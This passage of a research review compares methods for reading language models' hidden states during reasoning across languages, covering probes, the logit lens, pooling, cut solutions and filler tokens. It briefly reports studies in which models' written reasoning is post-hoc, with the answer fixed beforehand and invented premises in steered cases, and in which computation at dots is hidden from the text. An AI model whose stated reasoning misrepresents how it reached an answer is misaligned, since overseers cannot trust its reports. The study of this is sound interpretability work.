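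They also reject the last token because they consider it unstable for the short sentences in FLORES-200. Kargaran and colleagues used sentences from the same collection and found that the last token predicted performance as well as the weighted mean did, which is evidence against this as a general rule. However, the two studies used different measures of similarity, and the comparison by Al Ali and colleagues shows how much that can matter.

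Because token counts differ between languages, Hu and colleagues used the last token, while these two groups used the mean. The difference in token counts supports only their shared decision not to compare tokens by position.

Hu and colleagues found that reasoning was more similar across languages than recall, and it would be easy to test whether the choice of method affected this gap. One run of a model produces the states at every input token, so the same runs could supply the last token's state, the plain mean and the position-weighted mean. Each method would need its own baseline from unrelated questions. If the gap appeared with all three methods, it would not depend on which one the researchers used. If it appeared only at the last token, it would more likely reflect how the model begins its answer, including the answer's format.

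## Reading the reasoning from output tokens

The methods compared so far mostly use the question's tokens. A researcher could instead read the tokens that the model generates, where the reasoning appears in words. Hu and colleagues rejected this approach in one sentence. That had little effect on their study, because on reasoning tasks they restricted the model's replies to the permitted options, which left no written reasoning to read.

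Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer. These tokens are hard to compare, but a researcher who ignores them may miss most of the reasoning.

### One problem in two languages

In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) gave models math problems in English and told them which of eight languages to reason in. One problem was to simplify √242. When reasoning in English, Qwen 3 factorizes 242 into 2 × 11 × 11 and arrives at 11√2. It then squares this to check it, tries dividing by 11 first, and states the answer again. When reasoning in Chinese, it goes from the factors to 11√2 and stops. Translated into English, the Chinese solution has about a quarter as many words as the English one.

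Each state depends on the words already written, so a difference between states in the two solutions may come from the wording alone. For example, only the English run has a phrase like "Hmm, let me think" in its context. Two English runs can also differ in wording if the model picks its words with some randomness.

The reasoning also differs in length. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for DeepSeek R1, which nearly always kept to the language it was told to use.

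| Language | Reasoning tokens | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3,816 | – |
| Hindi | 3,521 | −8% |
| Turkish | 3,498 | −8% |
| Russian | 3,276 | −14% |
| Chinese | 3,009 | −21% |
| Arabic | 2,738 | −28% |
| Spanish | 2,677 | −30% |
| Korean | 2,140 | −44% |

Tokenization doesn't explain all of this. GPT-4o's English translations of the reasoning were still shorter than the reasoning originally written in English. GPT-4o may have tidied the text while translating, but the √242 example shows that the steps can differ too. The shorter reasoning was less successful on hard problems. On a 2025 competition set, DeepSeek R1 was right in 66% of its English attempts and 46% of its Korean ones, although its accuracy on an easier set was almost the same in every language.

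### The next word and the final answer

Another difficulty is that a probe that seems to find the model's conclusion may only be finding the word it is about to write.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the answer a model is about to name from the answer it finally gives. They gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and let them reason in writing. In solutions that ended correctly, they recorded the model's internal state just before it first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on these states, one to identify the candidate the model was about to name and the other to identify its final answer.

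In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%. Chance was 23.4% and 18.6%. The researchers summarize the difference as:

emission gap = (accuracy for next mention − chance) − (accuracy for final answer − chance)

This gives a gap of 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.70 for Qwen3.5-4B. The gap was also large in layers 20 to 28 of Qwen's 32, so the result was not specific to the top layer.

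The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who read only the token before the answer would have found a strong signal but learned little about when the model reached that answer.

A weak probe could also produce low scores, so Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the states. The probe detected this signal even at a tenth of its full strength. It can therefore detect weak signals of this kind, but the model might encode its real answer in a form that the probe can't detect.

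The pattern reversed in a test with Qwen3-8B and general exam questions, where a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far identified the final answer much more reliably than the next candidate. The model, questions, positions and probe all differed from the first test, so the cause is unclear. Perhaps the model could often guess the answer to an exam question at once but had to work out the puzzles. In the puzzle experiment, the final answer could be read no better than chance at the end of the prompt.

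### What is there before the reasoning starts

The last input token can't contain reasoning that the model does while writing its output. How much this matters depends on how much of the answer the model has already computed by the end of the prompt.

For some questions, a model's state at the last input token largely predicts the answer it will give after reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models questions with two possible answers. Each prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:", and they read the model's state at the colon. They took the direction from the average "no" state to the average "yes" state and used it to predict the model's answers to new questions. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, along with its accuracy with and without written reasoning.

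| Task | AUROC for the coming answer | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a historical statement anachronistic? | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Is a statement about sport plausible? | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Does a conclusion follow logically? | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The answer tended to be hardest to predict where written reasoning helped most. The other models also had their lowest AUROCs on logic, from 0.69 to 0.78. But written reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on anachronisms by 12 points, yet its answers there were perfectly predictable. Gemma 2 2B had an AUROC of only 0.688 on logic, even though reasoning didn't improve its accuracy there.

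Cox and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects the answer. They added it to the model's states at every token it generated, which flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same length. In some flipped cases, the written reasoning contained an invented premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. This shows that the direction influences the model while it reasons, but not that the state at the colon fixes the answer, since the researchers didn't change that state. In a separate test, replacing the reasoning with a misleading version changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though those answers had been almost perfectly predictable.

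Probes can also detect a model's choice of action early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, a linear probe predicted whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the model's internal states along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test.

Predicting whether a long calculation will succeed is harder. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on the last prompt token's state to predict whether a model's written solution to a mathematical problem would be right. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Llama-3.1-8B.

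| Problems | BERT, before the solution | Probe, before the solution | Probe, after the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with answer options | 53.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Olympiad problems | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |

Predictions from the state at the last prompt token were only 3 to 7 points better than predictions from the text alone, so much of the prediction may rest on signs of difficulty in the problem's wording. On Olympiad problems, reading the finished solution didn't help.

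Being able to predict a model's success also doesn't mean the model already has the answer. When Afzal and colleagues interrupted the model halfway through each of 100 Olympiad solutions and asked for an immediate answer, only 28 of its answers matched the ones it would eventually have reached.

### When the answer appears

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network for each layer to predict the final answer from hidden states throughout a model's reasoning. They applied this method to 12 kinds of task. In one, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The predicted probability of the correct answer stayed near 50% while the model counted, then rose above 90% after the last digit. On easier tasks, the first few hidden states roughly indicated the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching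 rather than planning.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar late rise for a model that can abstain from acting. A probe for the model's decision had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 at three points up to 75% of the way through the reasoning, hardly better than the 0.631 from the text, but reached 0.976 at the end. The paper warns that the final state may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written, so a high score there doesn't show that the stated reason came first.

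In other cases, the answer settles long before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how probable the final answer was after each reasoning step. Reasoning models often switched from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and later steps left that answer's probability unchanged. Stopping after that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

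These findings are compatible if models sometimes keep writing after they have the answer, as Qwen 3 does when it checks √242 in English. But in the counting task, the model can't determine the answer until the final digit. For tasks like that, the last input token shows how the reasoning starts and almost nothing about what follows. To compare this reasoning across languages, researchers need a way to make output tokens comparable.

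### Cutting solutions at equal fractions

One way is to compare equally complete solutions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues did this with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, including English, Chinese, Thai and Swahili. They also used translated problems from AIME, a much harder American competition. Their main models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek R1.

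The researchers made the model start its reasoning with a phrase in the language of the problem, which kept it from switching languages. Then they split the finished reasoning into sentences and kept only a given percentage from the start. At 30%, a solution of 20 sentences is cut after the sixth. They marked the shortened reasoning as finished and prompted the model for a number. They repeated this at every 10% of the reasoning on the school problems and every 5% on the competition problems.

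A correct answer at an early cut can mean two things. The model may have reached the answer internally, or it may have copied it from the sentences that remain. The latent reasoning score therefore gives less weight to correct answers that already appear in the text:

latent reasoning score = average over all cuts of a × (1 − g)

Here a is the model's accuracy at a cut, and g is the share of its correct answers that already appear in the visible reasoning. If the model is right 60% of the time at some cut and a quarter of its correct answers are already visible, that cut contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model.

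| Measure | English | German | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems, average accuracy | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| School problems, latent reasoning score | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Competition problems, average accuracy | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Competition problems, latent reasoning score | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

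On school problems, the model often had the answer before writing it, especially in languages with plenty of training text. On competition problems, this almost disappeared in every language.

Some early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took the school problems that the model could solve without any reasoning and changed one number in each. On 32% of the problems in English, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts. About a tenth of the edits hadn't changed the correct answer, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

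The researchers compared the languages internally by measuring the cosine similarity between the state at the final token of each shortened solution and the English state at the same fraction. Similarity was higher for languages with more training text, including Russian and Chinese, and lower for Japanese and Telugu. For German, it was almost as high when the model got the problem wrong as when it got it right, so a shared correct answer can't explain that similarity. For Thai, it was higher when the model was right. The logit lens also showed the correct answer rising through the layers similarly in every language.

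Cutting solutions at equal fractions gives one state per cut in every language, even when the solutions differ in length. But the same fraction of two solutions may fall at different stages of the reasoning. About 60% of the way through the English solution for √242, the model has reached 11√2 and started to check it. At the same point in the translated Chinese solution, it has only just written that 121 is 11 × 11. A low similarity between those two states would partly reflect the difference in progress.

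The amount of checking also depends on the model. Nemotron-32B, which has the same base model but different further training, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning and then continued at length, so even an early cut may come after it has solved the problem.

A researcher could instead align solutions by progress, for example at the first cut after which the model's answer no longer changes. The answers to the repeated prompts for a number are enough to find that cut. The wording before the cut would still differ between solutions. And because the cuts fall between sentences, the last token will usually be a punctuation mark, and which mark it is affects the similarity.

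### Scoring a whole answer phrase

Another approach is to supply the output text instead of letting the model write it. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions on reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. They placed the full text of each option after the question and used the logit lens to measure the option's probability at each layer.

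For an option with tokens w_1 to w_n, the score at a layer starts from the product:

p(option) = p(w_1 | question) × p(w_2 | question, w_1) × … × p(w_n | question, w_1, …, w_(n−1))

Each factor in the product comes from applying the output step to that layer's state at the preceding token. The first factor uses the last input token, and the rest use the option's own tokens. Longer phrases tend to get lower products, so the researchers adjusted for length. They scored each option in the language of the question and in English, then compared the two scores at every fourth layer.

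In the smaller models, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the middle layers favoured the English version even when the question was in another language. Gemma 2 27B favoured the version in the question's own language from layer 22 onwards. Across languages, a stronger preference for the question's language usually went with lower accuracy and less agreement with the answers in other languages, although this was less clear in the larger models. When Lim and colleagues added a vector pointing towards English at the last token of the prompt, smaller models performed better, which suggests that the preference has some effect on the answers.

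The method removes the problem of diverging texts, because the researcher chooses the words and can use exact translations. It also works for answers of several tokens, unlike the method in the earlier studies that used the logit lens on single words. However, the adjustment for length may not make languages fully comparable. Once a model has read the first pieces of a word, the remaining pieces are often easy to predict, so a language whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces could get a high average for reasons unrelated to the answer.

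The method also measures only how well an answer fits at each layer. Because the supplied phrase contains no reasoning, the method can't show how a model gets from one written step to the next.

### Averaging over generated tokens

If the state at a single output token depends too much on the next word, averaging over many tokens should reduce that dependence. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They asked the model to imagine the scene described by a picture caption and let it write 128 tokens. They then compared the top-layer state at the last of these tokens with the average over all 128.

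To judge a vector, the researchers checked whether captions of similar-looking pictures had similar vectors. A separate vision model determined which of the 1,024 pictures looked alike. The researchers used CKA to measure the agreement, as Zhou and colleagues had done for models trained on different languages.

The mean vector agreed with the pictures better than the state at any single token did. Combining the first, middle and final thirds of the text also worked better than using any one third. This was also true for mathematical problems, where the researchers compared the states with those for reference solutions. The gain disappeared when they paired captions with the wrong pictures, so it wasn't just a side effect of averaging.

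The mean over generated tokens also scored higher (0.410) than the mean over the caption prompt (0.184). Averaging over the prompt tokens did no better than using the best single tokens near the end, which supports reading the end of a prompt. The comparison with generated tokens may understate what the prompt contains, because the study normally used the top layer, and its prompt states scored best in the middle layers.

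Agreement with the pictures was lower during stock phrases at the start of the model's reply and rose as the text turned to the scene. When the researchers inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a reply, agreement rose sharply before the text gave any details of the scene. These changes did not occur when a different model read the same text. Output states therefore reflect more than the text itself, so they are worth reading even though they are hard to compare.

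Averaging reduces the influence of particular words and gives every reply one vector. But a fixed number of tokens covers different amounts of reasoning. For DeepSeek R1, 128 tokens would be 3% of an average English solution and 6% of a Korean one. Averaging over the whole solution would avoid this, but the English average for √242 would include a long stretch of checking that the Chinese solution lacks. As is usual with pooling, neither average shows when a step took place.

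### Replacing the words with dots

The most controlled method removes the wording altogether. Some large models answer more accurately when meaningless "filler tokens", such as a row of dots, come between the question and the answer. The model can use its states at the dots for further computation, but the dots themselves don't reveal that computation.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied the effect of filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Counting sequences worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less.

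The researchers used the logit lens to see what the states at the dots contained. Some questions asked for the sum of two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. With ten dots, the first number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

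Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by replacing the attention keys and values at the dots with those from another question. In the simplest task, where the model adds a given number to one recalled fact, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the task with two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable had 93% of the effect of replacing the whole row.

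Filler solves several problems because every run has the same sequence of output tokens, and none of them states a step of the reasoning. A researcher could put 25 dots after the English and Arabic versions of a question and compare the model's states at each dot. But the text before the dots would still differ, and the model might not reach the same stage at the same dot. Even for one model and one task, the place where the second number was most readable moved by up to four dots when the researchers ran the model at a different numerical precision.

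Computation at filler tokens also seems to differ from written reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its solution to a system of equations, each intermediate value became readable just before the model wrote it. With dots instead of written reasoning, the values were spread across the dots, and they appeared through the layers in the same order as when the model had no filler and computed everything at the answer position. The dots seem to give the model more positions for the computation it would otherwise do at that one, so reading them reveals more about that computation than about a long chain of thought. The comparison covers one task, and the researchers describe it as visual, not as proof of two distinct procedures.

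The method also needs a model that benefits from filler. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition. In the main experiments the researchers supplied the dots, but Kimi K2.5 could also write its own when told not to reason in words, which raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%. The logit lens could pick up the intermediate results in all the tasks because a word or number can name them, which may not be true of many steps in a longer argument.
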